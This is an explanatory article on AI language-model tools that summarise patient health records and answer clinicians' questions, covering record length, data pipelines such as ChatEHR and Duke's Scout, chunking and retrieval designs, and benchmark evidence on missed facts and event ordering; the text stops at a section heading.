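# AI Systems That Summarise Patient Records and Answer Questions About Them: Benefits, Errors and the Tests Needed Before Clinical Use

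## Patient records, language models and the chat window

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital or clinic's digital file on a patient. It holds notes from doctors, nurses and therapists, test results, medication lists, orders, and images and their reports. Several companies and hospitals now offer software that passes all or part of this file to an AI language model, which writes a summary for the clinician. Many of these products also have a chat window where the clinician can ask questions and follow-up questions about the patient. The technology was a research demonstration in early 2024, and by late 2026 hundreds of health systems used it, most visibly in the United States.

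### Why the record is hard to read

The most obvious difficulty with patient records is their length. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes that emergency physicians in one Wisconsin health system could open when a patient arrived, across 730,968 visits between 2006 and early 2023. In 2006, the year the records system went live, the median patient had 5 notes totalling 1,735 words. In 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, which is longer than *Fahrenheit 451*, and nearly one patient in five had a chart longer than *Moby Dick*. Patients admitted to an ordinary ward had a median of 95,411 words. An emergency physician often takes on three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes per patient for reading the chart, the interview, the examination, tests and treatment.

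These counts are, if anything, low, because they leave out laboratory and radiology reports and every note from another organisation. The missing outside notes matter because few patients get all their care in one place. Over the whole period, patients whose primary care doctor worked in the same health system had a median of 55,642 words on file, compared with 6,724 for everyone else. Some of the patients in the second group were new to the system or healthy, but many presumably had more records at other organisations.

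Much of the text is also repetition. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, compared the wording of 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the writer's own notes and half from other people's. Doctors at every level of training copied text, and so did nurses and therapists. Steinkamp and colleagues suspect that the habit is adaptive, meaning that clinicians copy to solve some problem the software leaves them with.

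Clinicians call the result "note bloat", meaning notes lengthened by text that is repetitive or does not help the patient's care. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* cites an estimate by Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of record software, that its customers' notes doubled in length between 2009 and 2018. Commentators usually blame careless copying and billing rules that demand detailed documentation, but evidence on the causes is limited.

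Copying text between notes wastes the reader's time and, worse, lets entries contradict each other. Suppose a cardiologist stops a patient's blood thinner in February and the medication list is updated that day. In March a surgeon writes a note and pastes in the history from January, which still includes the blood thinner. In April a letter arrives from another hospital with an older dose. Anyone who relies on the latest document will wrongly think the patient still takes the drug. To get the right answer, a reader has to work out who wrote each entry, when, and whether they had checked the fact or copied it. A summary of this record has to give one version or note that the versions conflict.

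### What a language model does with it

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text should come next. When trained at sufficient scale, it can summarise documents and answer questions. Its training gives it much general medical knowledge but no information about the particular patient, so the input must include the patient's facts as well as the question.

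A language model reads a patient's chart as tokens, units of text that are somewhat shorter than an English word on average. In the Wisconsin data, the median chart of 58,662 words came to 98,308 tokens, or about 1.7 tokens a word. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take in at once, including the question and the earlier conversation. The median chart would just have fitted in the 128,000-token window of GPT-4 Turbo, one of the leading models when Patterson and colleagues wrote. But a quarter of the charts ran past 279,576 tokens, more than twice the limit, and those long charts belong to the patients for whom a summary would help most. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same year, could take in millions of tokens, so length alone soon stopped being a reason to leave out parts of a chart.

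Patient records can also contain images, signals and audio, such as X-rays, heart tracings and recordings of visits. A model that accepts any of these as well as text is called multimodal.

Three more terms describe how far the output can be trusted. Grounding means tying each statement in an answer to a passage in the record, so that "the blood thinner was stopped in February" comes with a link to the cardiologist's note. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the record supports, such as a stroke that no document mentions. An omission is a relevant fact that the summary leaves out, such as the serious bleed that led the cardiologist to stop the drug. Grounding helps much more with hallucinations than with omissions, because a reader who doubts a statement can follow its link or notice that it has none, but has no similar way to notice a missing fact.

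### What the clinician sees

The software reaches clinicians in two forms. The first is a summary that appears in the chart without anyone asking for it. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting* describes Epic's version, which covers a patient's care since the clinician last saw them, including care at other organisations. On hospital rounds, a doctor can get a short update on a familiar patient or a full account of a new one.

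The other form is a chat box, beside the chart or in a separate program. In *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback* (Southwick, 2026), Garrett Adams, a vice president of research and development at Epic, gives two sample questions: what the patient is allergic to, and which migraine treatments the patient has tried and how well they worked. The chat box presents both answers in the same confident prose, but producing them takes very different work. Allergies normally have their own field in the record. The migraine question requires finding every treatment attempt in years of notes, distinguishing new prescriptions from copied ones, and judging from scattered remarks whether each drug helped.

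The designers of a ready-made summary decide in advance what kinds of information are important, whereas a clinician using a chat box has to know what to ask. A clinician who has never heard about a patient's bleed has no particular reason to ask about bleeding.

In April 2024, Google gave an early demonstration of both long-record search and medical conversation. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, presented Med-Gemini, a family of models adapted from Gemini for medical use. They tested the models, which were not for sale, on finding a fact buried in a long, de-identified health record, and showed sample conversations about medical images. They called for rigorous validation before anyone deployed such models at scale. The following month, their Google colleagues Corrado and Barral (2024) wrote in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* that considerable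 further research was needed before real-world use could even be considered. They wanted tests for bias, safety and reliability, and tests of the model both alone and working with human experts.

### How far use has spread

Other companies' products were in hospitals within two years. Epic matters most because it holds 43.7% of the American market for acute-care hospital records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic calls its assistant for clinicians Art. In February 2026 Epic reported that clinicians used Insights, the feature that condenses the chart before a visit, over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025. In August its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, told customers that more than 300 healthcare organisations were using Art's summaries.

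Those numbers show that the summaries are in wide use, but not how closely anyone read them. Epic also reports that 68% of the users it surveyed said that summaries drawing on other organisations' notes had turned up information they would not otherwise have found. That is a real benefit if it holds up, and it is plausible given how scattered records are. But this is the vendor's own survey of impressions, and it can't detect omissions, since a clinician who never opened the notes can't know what the summary left out. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* (2026) reports that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, but that figure also covers billing and patient messaging, so it is weak evidence about summaries.

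Epic's question-answering tool is newer. Southwick reported that a pilot of "conversational chat within the chart" began at Tampa General Hospital in March 2026. Heymann (2026), of the market-research firm Galen Growth, calls the tool Ask Art and dates it to about 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a pilot that began the following spring. He also notes that Ambience Healthcare, a start-up, released a chat tool inside Epic's software in August 2025.

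OpenAI joined them on 1 September 2026, when its *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a connection to Epic. It had launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of its chatbot for hospitals and health systems, in January. Clinicians can bring the record into ChatGPT or, at some hospitals, open ChatGPT inside the chart. OpenAI suggests questions such as what has changed since the last visit and which follow-ups are still open, and the answers cite the supporting entries. The seven launch partners include HCA Healthcare, Memorial Sloan Kettering and UCSF, whose health system was also a pilot site.

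According to OpenAI's setup guide, *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, each clinician signs in with their own Epic account, and ChatGPT can reach only what that account may open: notes, medications, conditions, visits and laboratory results. ChatGPT cannot change the record, place an order or message a patient. OpenAI leaves the clinician responsible for checking the source. Epic pointed out that the connection uses freely available interfaces, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported. The interfaces follow FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data, so other developers can build similar connections.

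Some hospitals have built their own assistants. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one inside Epic at a European university hospital, which runs on the hospital's own servers to keep patient data on site. Twenty-eight physicians tried it for a month, mostly to summarise, look things up and draft notes. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations. This is about 14 or 15 each, which is steady use but not yet the normal way of reading a chart. Users sent in less feedback after the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that a hospital can't rely on volunteered complaints to find faults. Stanford has its own tool, ChatEHR. The University of Pennsylvania's tool, described in Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* (2026), links each answer to its sources and was still in testing in January 2026, with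 just over 50 users.

### Which hospitals adopted first

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 US hospitals. They found that 31.5% used generative AI, which produces new text or images, within their record system, and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025 used generative AI.

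The increase is smaller than it looks because the 2024 question covered only AI integrated with the record. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, so use roughly doubled in a year. Much of that use has little to do with reading old records. The most common application, at 73% of hospitals, was ambient documentation, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. AI was used to write discharge summaries at 34% of hospitals, to summarise the chart when one nurse hands over to another at 33%, and to summarise it when a patient arrives from another care setting at 26%. The questionnaire did not cover pre-visit summaries or chat boxes for clinicians, so there is no national count of either.

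Everson and colleagues also used the 2024 survey to compare hospitals' adoption of generative AI with their checks on predictive AI, the older software that estimates, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis. The survey covered three checks using the hospital's own data: testing for accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring after launch. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or planning to within a year, those that ran all three checks on most or all of their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than those that ran only one (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6).

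More checking did not always go with a later start. Before adjustment for size, wealth and other characteristics, 28% of hospitals that did no checks were using generative AI, against 61% of those with one check and 40% of those with all three. Everson and colleagues suggest that the slower hospitals were a mixture, some with little experience of AI and others experienced and careful. The study can't prove that caution caused the delay, because it looked at a single point in time and the checks concerned predictive models, which are much easier to score than a page of prose.

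The record vendor seems to have mattered more. In 2024, 49% of hospitals with Epic's record system were using generative AI, compared with 16% of those with Oracle's. Hospitals that got predictive models from their record vendor were 22.4 percentage points more likely to have already started using generative AI than those that got them only elsewhere. Everson and colleagues worry that some of the fastest adopters were poorly equipped to oversee the tools, which leaves more of the work of ensuring safety to the vendors.

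## How a record is put before the model

A model can report only the facts that the software sends it, so much of a tool's safety depends on how its builders design that software. The best-documented example is ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built into Epic for its own clinicians. After a pilot with 150 users, Stanford opened it in September 2025 to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and how people used it.

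### From the click to the prompt

The clinician clicks a ChatEHR tab in the patient's chart. ChatEHR takes the clinician's login and the patient's identity from Epic, so nobody has to copy and paste. The clinician then uses a menu to choose the kinds of data to include, such as notes, medication orders or laboratory results, and the dates to cover.

Next the software has to fetch the data. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes three approaches that Stanford's engineers tried. They began with Epic's reporting database, but it updates only overnight, so an answer given in the afternoon would have left out that morning's blood results. They then added live messages from other hospital systems, but keeping the two sources reconciled was too complex, so they settled on FHIR.

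FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) divides a record into small units called resources, each with a type, such as a laboratory result, a medication order or a document. Each type has the same fields whichever company's software holds it. For example, a potassium result includes a code for the test, the value, the unit, the time and the patient's identifier. A program can therefore request a patient's laboratory results since January from any system that supports the standard and receive them in a predictable format. Some of Stanford's data, including referral records and information about organ transplants, isn't supplied as FHIR, and ChatEHR processes it in its original format.

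Raw FHIR is poor input for a model because so much of it is labels and codes. ChatEHR rewrites the data in a form that suits the model and keeps the identifiers in the background for auditing. The potassium result might shrink from dozens of lines to one, with a date, a test name and a value.

ChatEHR then counts the tokens and chooses a model based on the count. If the material is too big for the model's context window, ChatEHR splits it into pieces and sends them to the model in parallel.

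The model also receives a standing set of instructions, called a system prompt. Stanford tested three versions, each on five questions about ten patients, and a physician scored the 150 answers. The highest-scoring version tells the model to rely only on the patient's notes and not to fill gaps with general medical knowledge. If the notes don't contain the answer, the model should explain that the information is missing or may fall outside the selected dates.

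Most answers came back in under 20 seconds, including the time to assemble the record. Larger records took up to 50 seconds, with two-thirds of that spent on assembly, and for complex patients assembly took up over 95% of the response time. Stanford HAI claims "sub-second response times", which can't be the total time from question to answer but may be the time for one step.

### Sending a fixed subset

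Designers have four main ways to fill the model's context window. They can send a subset of notes chosen by a fixed rule, send the whole record, search the record for relevant passages (retrieval), or let the model plan and run the searches itself (agentic search).

The assistant that Yuksel describes, at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, mostly uses a fixed rule to choose what the model sees. The model is Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes and anyone can download, and it runs on a $400,000 server that the hospital also uses for other work. Every prompt opens with the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and vaccinations. Each clinical entry includes the date it was recorded, which gives the model a chance to spot old information. The software then lists the patient's signed documents in date order and drops letters addressed to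 the patient and documents with little content. It includes at most 20 of the rest, stopping at 50,000 characters.

That limit is roughly 8,000 words, about a seventh of the median emergency patient's chart in Wisconsin. Yuksel calls the design retrieval, which is accurate for medical literature, where the model writes its own search queries. But by his description, the system filters the patient's own documents the same way whatever the clinician asks.

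A fixed rule is fast, needs little compute and is easy to explain. It works well when the important facts are in the parts of the record it selects, but it fails without any sign when they are elsewhere. One summary tool inside Epic used only a few of the notes on file.

Clinicians in Brussels still found the assistant useful, and more than half of the people who tried it came back at least once a week. They asked for specific information in 36.8% of conversations, for summaries in 26.5% and for help writing notes in 20.7%. A fixed subset of documents works least well for requests for specific information, because the fact a clinician wants may be in a document outside the subset.

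### Sending the whole record

ChatEHR can put a patient's entire history before the model, so no search step can overlook a crucial note. The drawback is the amount of text the model must process. ChatEHR's largest records run to 20 million tokens, about 200 times the Wisconsin median. In its first three months of general use, it processed more than 19 billion tokens over 23,000 sessions, or about 830,000 tokens a session.

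The "sessions" in that average may be answers, because Shah and colleagues also count 16,427 conversations and 23,633 answers over roughly the same period. If so, the average per conversation would be nearer 1.2 million tokens. About 35% of queries involved fewer than 120,000 tokens, so a minority of very long charts must account for much of the total.

The average query cost $0.16, and the models cost about $1,500 a month. This works out at around 20 cents per million tokens. At that rate, one question about a 20-million-token record would cost about $4. That is still little compared with the cost of a physician's time, but it would add up if the whole record were sent again with every follow-up question.

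About three-quarters of sessions consisted of a single question and answer. Requests for summaries made up 30.3% of queries, and requests to check the record for something, such as recent chemotherapy, made up another 27.6%. Diagnostic radiology and infectious diseases were the heaviest users, which makes sense because doctors in both specialties often see new patients who already have a long history on file.

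By July 2026, according to the Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page, the system had more than 3,400 active users and had processed 140 billion tokens over 150,000 sessions. That is about 930,000 tokens a session, so the typical load had not fallen. The chat window accounted for 40% of usage. The rest came from other software that calls ChatEHR directly, mostly to ask the same question about many patients, such as whether they might qualify for hospice care.

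ChatEHR can use a whole record, but clinicians usually give it only part of one. They included every available type of data in only a third of sessions in the first three months. In the others, they left something out, perhaps for good reason, and the model had no access to it.

### What merging loses

A 20-million-token record needs more than 20 calls to a model with a one-million-token window, because each window must also hold the instructions, the question and the answer. The system then has to combine the partial answers into one, and this step uses only those answers, not the record.

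*SPD-RAG* (2026) describes two problems that researchers have identified with this approach in long documents: dependency, where a passage can't be understood without a passage in another piece, and conflict, where pieces contradict each other.

Both would affect the patient whose cardiologist stopped a blood thinner in February. Stanford splits some of its work by type of data, so suppose that one call reads the medication list and another reads the notes. The first call reports that the drug was stopped. The second finds the drug in the history that the surgeon pasted in March and reports that the patient takes it. A model given all the documents could detect that the surgeon's paragraph matches January's word for word. But the merging step receives only two short statements, and the wrong one has the later date.

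Other facts are lost before the merging starts. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, might rise slowly for eight years, but too little in any single year to stand out. If each call covers one year, every call's output may omit the rise, and the merging step can't restore a trend that is missing from its input.

It is unclear how much splitting a long record harms the answers in practice. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) reports a test on 115 documents of 100 pages or more, which the researchers cut into pieces of at most 100 pages. They put each question to every piece and merged the results. The merged answers scored 0.193, against 0.204 when the model received each document in one request, so splitting made almost no difference. Both scores were far below the 0.444 that the model achieved on shorter documents. The researchers blame lost context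 between pieces and a merging step that could not recover evidence missed in every piece. The test used general documents, not patient charts, and at an average of 121 pages most would have made only two pieces, which is a much easier case than a chart cut into 20.

Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built *ObGynLongBench* from real patient records, with 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. They tried several ways of presenting the same records to three small Qwen models. In one, the model read the record a week at a time and rewrote a running summary after each week. This used 61,968 tokens per question, twice as many as reading the record straight through, and accuracy was slightly lower, at 57.9% against 59.6%. The drop was larger on questions that depended on evidence spread across the pregnancy, from 56.4% to 51.7%. The records averaged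 only about 31,000 tokens, so a long hospital chart would need many more rewrites, each of which could lose information.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates errors caused by dependencies between pieces from errors caused by bad merging, and finds that splitting a long text can help when a task needs little reasoning across pieces. Weaker models working on pieces often do better than a stronger one reading everything at once. Splitting suits a question like "Has this patient ever reacted to penicillin?" because a single piece can answer it. It works poorly for finding out which migraine drugs worked, since the prescription and the remark about whether it helped may be months apart.

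### Retrieval and agentic search

Retrieval avoids splitting the record by sending the model much less of it. The software cuts the notes into passages and converts each passage, and the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model only the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In the pregnancy test, this used about 4,300 tokens per question, a seventh of the total, and accuracy was within a point of the accuracy with the whole record.

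The search is weak because it runs only once, on the wording of the question. A doctor who asks whether it is safe to restart a blood thinner needs the note about the patient vomiting blood in 2019, but that note may not resemble the question much. Summaries are harder still, because "summarise this patient" doesn't point to any particular passage, and they are among the most common requests from clinicians. Designers often make the search favour recent notes, which makes clinical sense, but in Xiang and colleagues' test this lowered scores by about two points on the questions with spread-out evidence.

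Agentic search lets the model search the record again after seeing its first results. Duke University's health system built its assistant, Scout, this way. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, give the example of a question about how a drug affected a patient's laboratory values. Scout first finds when doctors ordered the drug and then looks for results from the right period. One language model, the orchestrator, plans these steps and hands them to subagents, which are further model calls that each handle one kind of data, such as notes or laboratory values. Scout uses a shorter process for simple questions about notes. It also fetches the data as soon as a user calls up a patient, which hides some of the delay that ChatEHR's users experience.

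Scout's other main feature is its citations. Every item of data has a unique identifier, which the subagents pass along with whatever they find. Each claim in the final answer has a citation, which opens an "evidence card" when clicked, showing the original data or the relevant lines of the note. The Brussels assistant lists documents for the answer as a whole, so the reader has to work out which document supports which claim. ChatEHR had no automatic citations when Shah and colleagues wrote, but they planned to add them.

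Duke made Scout available to 8,306 clinician accounts on 9 July 2026, after a trial and a limited launch. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and early August 2026. About 40% of the tasks were summaries. Each task was separate, and users could not ask follow-up questions, though judging by ChatEHR's figures, most probably would not have asked any.

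Searching step by step does not save tokens, at least on short records. The agent in the pregnancy test used slightly more tokens than the whole record contained, although it also scored best, at 64.2%. Scout's 90 billion tokens come to about 1.2 million per task, because the count includes every step of every search. The median answer took 40 seconds, and one in ten took more than two and a half minutes.

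Each added step is also another place where the system can fail. In May 2026 Duke's testers found that a subagent could break down after it had begun to return evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, when the subagent's turn ended, so in principle it could have written an answer without any supporting evidence, which the citations are meant to prevent. Duke moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer and added two tests that run before every release.

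### Outside records, scanned pages and date limits

All four designs depend on the data reaching the software. Records from other organisations are the most obvious gap. More than half of ChatEHR's sessions included them. In one case, a Stanford pathologist had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node without reaching a specific diagnosis, until ChatEHR found an earlier one from another institution that led to the answer. The Brussels assistant takes only the ten most recent outside documents, and only discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports. The hospital made the strong assumption that discharge letters contain everything a clinician needs to know.

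Data inside the hospital can also fail to reach the model. In the Brussels pilot, a clinician reported that a summary had left out pathology results. The hospital's FHIR service had not indexed them properly, so they never reached the model, and a better model would have left them out too.

These systems often miss scanned pages, because a scan is a picture and has no text to extract until another program converts it. When Stanford added outside records to ChatEHR, users immediately asked for scanned documents too. The Brussels hospital runs outside PDFs through a conversion program, and Duke lets users upload documents to Scout themselves, which works if the clinician knows the document exists.

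Date limits are different in that someone chooses them, often to save money. At Duke, the median task that covered a patient's whole history cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the "all history" option with a two-year window, though clinicians can still search further back by typing in the dates. By late September the median Scout task cost $0.09, partly because of the shorter windows. Duke also reports that the models' token prices have dropped by more than 70%, so the case for the limit is weaker than when Duke introduced it.

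A bleed from three years ago would fall outside that window. ChatEHR's instructions partly address this by telling the model to mention the date range when it can't find an answer. That helps a clinician who asks about bleeding, but not one who asks for a summary, because the model will find plenty to summarise within the dates it has.

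## How well models find and connect facts in a long record

Even when the software sends the right notes, the model needs three abilities to summarise them. It must find a fact that appears in only one note, such as a serious bleed. It must combine facts from different visits, such as a prescription from one clinic and a remark at another about whether the drug worked. It must also get the order of events right, so that it doesn't report a drug as current after a doctor has stopped it. Models are now good at finding single mentions in records of moderate length, but much worse at combining and ordering facts.

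### Finding one mention

Google's 2024 test of Med-Gemini was an early attempt to measure how well a model finds a single fact in a very long record. Saab and colleagues took 200 examples from 44 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records from one American hospital. Each example had more than 100 notes and between 200,000 and 700,000 words, three to twelve times the length of the median emergency chart in Wisconsin. Med-Gemini had to determine whether the patient had a particular condition, symptom or procedure that the notes mentioned only once. Three physicians had voted on each example and judged the problem present in 121 of the 200.

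A single mention of a condition is easy to misread. It may be in the family history, next to an unticked box, or written as an abbreviation with several meanings. Saab and colleagues therefore used two prompts. The first gave the model a worked example and told it to list every passage about the condition. The second told it to decide from those passages whether the patient had the condition.

Med-Gemini's results were compared with those of a method that Google researchers had built by hand. That method tags conditions in each note, then applies written rules to choose the reliable tags and combine them. Med-Gemini had lower precision (the share of positive answers that were right), at 0.77 against 0.85, but slightly higher recall (the share of real cases found), at 0.76 against 0.73.

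Med-Gemini found about 92 of the 121 real cases and missed about 29. It also raised about 27 false alarms among the other 79, or one in three. The older, hand-built method missed about 33 cases but raised only about 16 false alarms. Med-Gemini was right about 144 times out of 200 and the older method about 151 times, while a program that always answered yes would have been right 121 times. Med-Gemini's result was impressive because it needed one example and no rules, whereas the older method needs new engineering for each new condition. Still, a clinician could hardly rely on a search that misses about one case in four.

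More recent models do much better on shorter records. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested 14 open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, on the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. Each model received the whole record, mostly in Finnish, and answered 1,664 questions that experts had already answered. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3%, and a Qwen model less than half its size scored 95.1%. Many of the questions required some understanding of the text, since a program that only matched words scored 45.4%.

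The averages hide large differences between questions. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 95.7% across models on the percentage of tumour cells that carried the progesterone receptor, a measure that helps doctors choose treatment. The researchers also asked each question in two wordings, and Llama-3.1-70B's two answers agreed in meaning 97.3% of the time. But 2.9% of its answers contained clinically significant errors. In 0.96% of cases, one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error, and a doctor who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

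The Finnish records were also short, at 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. The longest was less than a tenth as long as the shortest record in the Med-Gemini test.

### Why a short fact gets lost

Language models use a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight each time the model produces a new one. The weights add up to one. Relevant text gets more weight, but the rest of the record takes up part of the total.

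In a simplified calculation, a relevant passage has *n* tokens, each with *r* times the weight of an ordinary token, and the rest of the record has *N* tokens. The passage's share of the attention is then *nr* / (*nr* + *N*). If *r* is 3,000, a ten-token sentence gets 75% of the attention in a record of 10,000 tokens but only 23% in a record of 100,000. A 200-token passage would still get 86% in the longer record. Real models run many of these calculations in parallel and learn to focus them, so the numbers are not predictions, but they show why short facts are harder to find in long records. Copied text adds to the problem, because an outdated medication list looks as relevant as the current one and takes attention away from it.

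Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, tested directly how the length of the evidence affects whether models can use it. For each question in biomedicine, mathematics and general knowledge, they prepared three versions of the evidence, from a bare answer to a full explanation. They then hid the evidence at different points in about 20,000 tokens of similar but useless text. All seven models did worse with the shortest evidence, especially when it came late in the text. The models had no trouble with the shortest version by itself. GPT-4o, for example, answered 98% of the biomedical questions correctly from it. The longer versions sometimes gave the answer more than once, so the test partly measured the effect of repetition. This may make it more relevant to patient records, where copying repeats some facts dozens of times while a drug reaction may appear once.

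In other kinds of text, researchers have found that models often miss information in the middle of a long input, but the evidence for patient records is weaker. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, looked for this effect in MedAlign, a set of real records with questions and answers from clinicians. Basu divided each patient's timeline into tenths and found that six models averaged 59.5% accuracy when the answer was 20–30% of the way through, and 37.6% when it was 70–80% of the way through.

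This 21.9-point gap between the best and worst tenths is weak evidence for Basu's interpretation that information gets lost in the middle, because neither tenth is in the middle by the paper's own definition. Accuracy was 43.2% across the middle 40% of the timeline and 45.2% elsewhere. The best and worst of any ten groups will also differ somewhat by chance, and here the confidence intervals overlapped. The models were also old, with context windows of at most 32,000 tokens. The average record had about 78,000 tokens, so they generally could not have read a whole record at once.

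There is better evidence that extra text makes models' answers worse. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) gave models either the notes each question was based on or all the patient's notes, and another language model graded the answers. On questions about hospital stays, with records of more than 8,000 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 74.2 out of 100 with the relevant notes and 62.5 with all the notes. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 72.4 to 66.9, although a medical model of the same size did slightly better with all the notes. The larger Qwen model lost accuracy even though the longest records, at about 39,000 tokens, were far shorter than the maximum it can read.

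Old facts are also the least tested. *TIMER* (2025), a study of how to train models on patient timelines, finds that questions in human-written test sets mostly concern the last quarter of the record. A model could therefore score well on these sets but be poor at finding a bleed from ten years ago.

### Combining facts across visits

Testing whether a model can find one named fact overstates how ready it is to write summaries, because a summary also requires it to work out which facts are important. Errors also accumulate. A model that gets each fact right 95.3% of the time, as the best Finnish result suggests, would get ten independent facts all right only about 62% of the time. With Med-Gemini's recall of 0.76, it would find all ten about 6% of the time. Errors tend to cluster in difficult records, so the true chances of getting all ten would be higher, but a summary of a complex patient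 can easily need more than ten facts.

Some facts that belong in a summary, such as a slow decline in kidney function, may not appear in any single note. Models are much less accurate when they have to work out a fact from several notes.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured that drop in *MedLoCoMo*. They chose 100 patients with many hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and used a language model to turn each admission's notes and coded data into a conversation between a doctor and the patient. The timelines averaged about 30 admissions and 74,512 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose context window could hold any of them in full, answered 88.4% of questions correctly when the evidence was in one admission and 39.9% when it was spread over several.

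The gap may be partly due to the grading. Reference answers had at most ten words, which is enough to say why doctors stopped a drug but too few to describe in detail how a disease progressed. But the conversations were tidier than a real chart and had none of its pasted text, so the test was easier in that respect. GPT-5.1 was also good at recognising when the record did not contain an answer, which matters in a clinic, and did so 90.2% of the time.

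Medical training did not consistently improve results. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of its open Gemma 3 model, answered 12.9% of the questions that spanned admissions, while the ordinary version answered 23.8%. AlMannaa and colleagues and Saukkoriipi and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from medical models. These findings suggest that the main difficulty is handling the record, not a lack of medical knowledge.

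The strongest evidence from real charts comes from *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 68 Stanford patients, with a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting the patient to hospital, along with answers that drew only on earlier notes. Physicians checked the results and kept 508 of the 675 questions. The researchers broke each answer into separate facts, with a median of five per answer, and counted how many appeared in a model's response.

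Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, at 0.78, so even the best system left out more than a fifth of the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.73 and GPT 5.4 reached 0.72, and three open models did about as well. Their makers have since released stronger models, so higher scores may now be possible. The statements the models did include were almost always true, with 99.2% matching the chart in a sample of 50 questions.

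Some missing facts were not mistakes. Physicians accepted at least one other reading of 87 out of 100 sampled questions. When Cahoon and colleagues scored each response against whichever reading suited it best, recall rose by 0.12 on average. Taking the best of several scores favours the models, but they still left facts out. The scoring also counts every fact equally, so leaving out a minor detail lowers the score as much as leaving out a cancer.

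When the models read as many recent notes as would fit, recall was about 0.12 lower on questions that needed evidence from several encounters. In one case, the models were asked about earlier rashes and their treatment in a stem cell transplant patient with a worsening facial rash. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all left out that two previous treatments had helped and that the patient's chronic rash varied with the dose of a cancer drug. Those facts would have helped a doctor tell the old rash from a possible new infection.

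### Getting the order right

Putting events in order is hard because a note's date shows when someone wrote it, not when the events in it happened. The model often has to work out the timing from phrases such as "last spring".

Mistakes of this kind occurred repeatedly in the Stanford test. For a patient with a kidney infection, a model reading recent notes mixed up separate admissions and missed the culture report from the latest urinary infection, so its answer didn't name the bacterium or say which antibiotics worked against it. For another patient, who had stomach pain and a history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the episodes of December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022, when lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. Leaving out those admissions could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

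Across models reading recent notes, recall was 0.67 on questions about how a disease had progressed and 0.76 on questions about imaging. The Finnish study also suggests that some models struggle with questions about the order of events. Accuracy varied most on whether a patient had received cancer treatment before surgery, ranging from 4.7% to 98.7% across models.

Models can struggle to put even a short record in order. In *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) had five open models write discharge summaries and the daily assessments that doctors enter for intensive-care patients. For the daily assessments, the models received the current day's data alone, with the previous day's note, or with every earlier note. Even the fullest version averaged only 6,875 tokens. Kruse and colleagues conclude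 that longer context windows help models take in more material but don't consistently improve their clinical reasoning, and that models still struggle to follow how a patient's condition changes. The models were small, and two of them could hold only 4,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about current leading models.

### Whole record or retrieval

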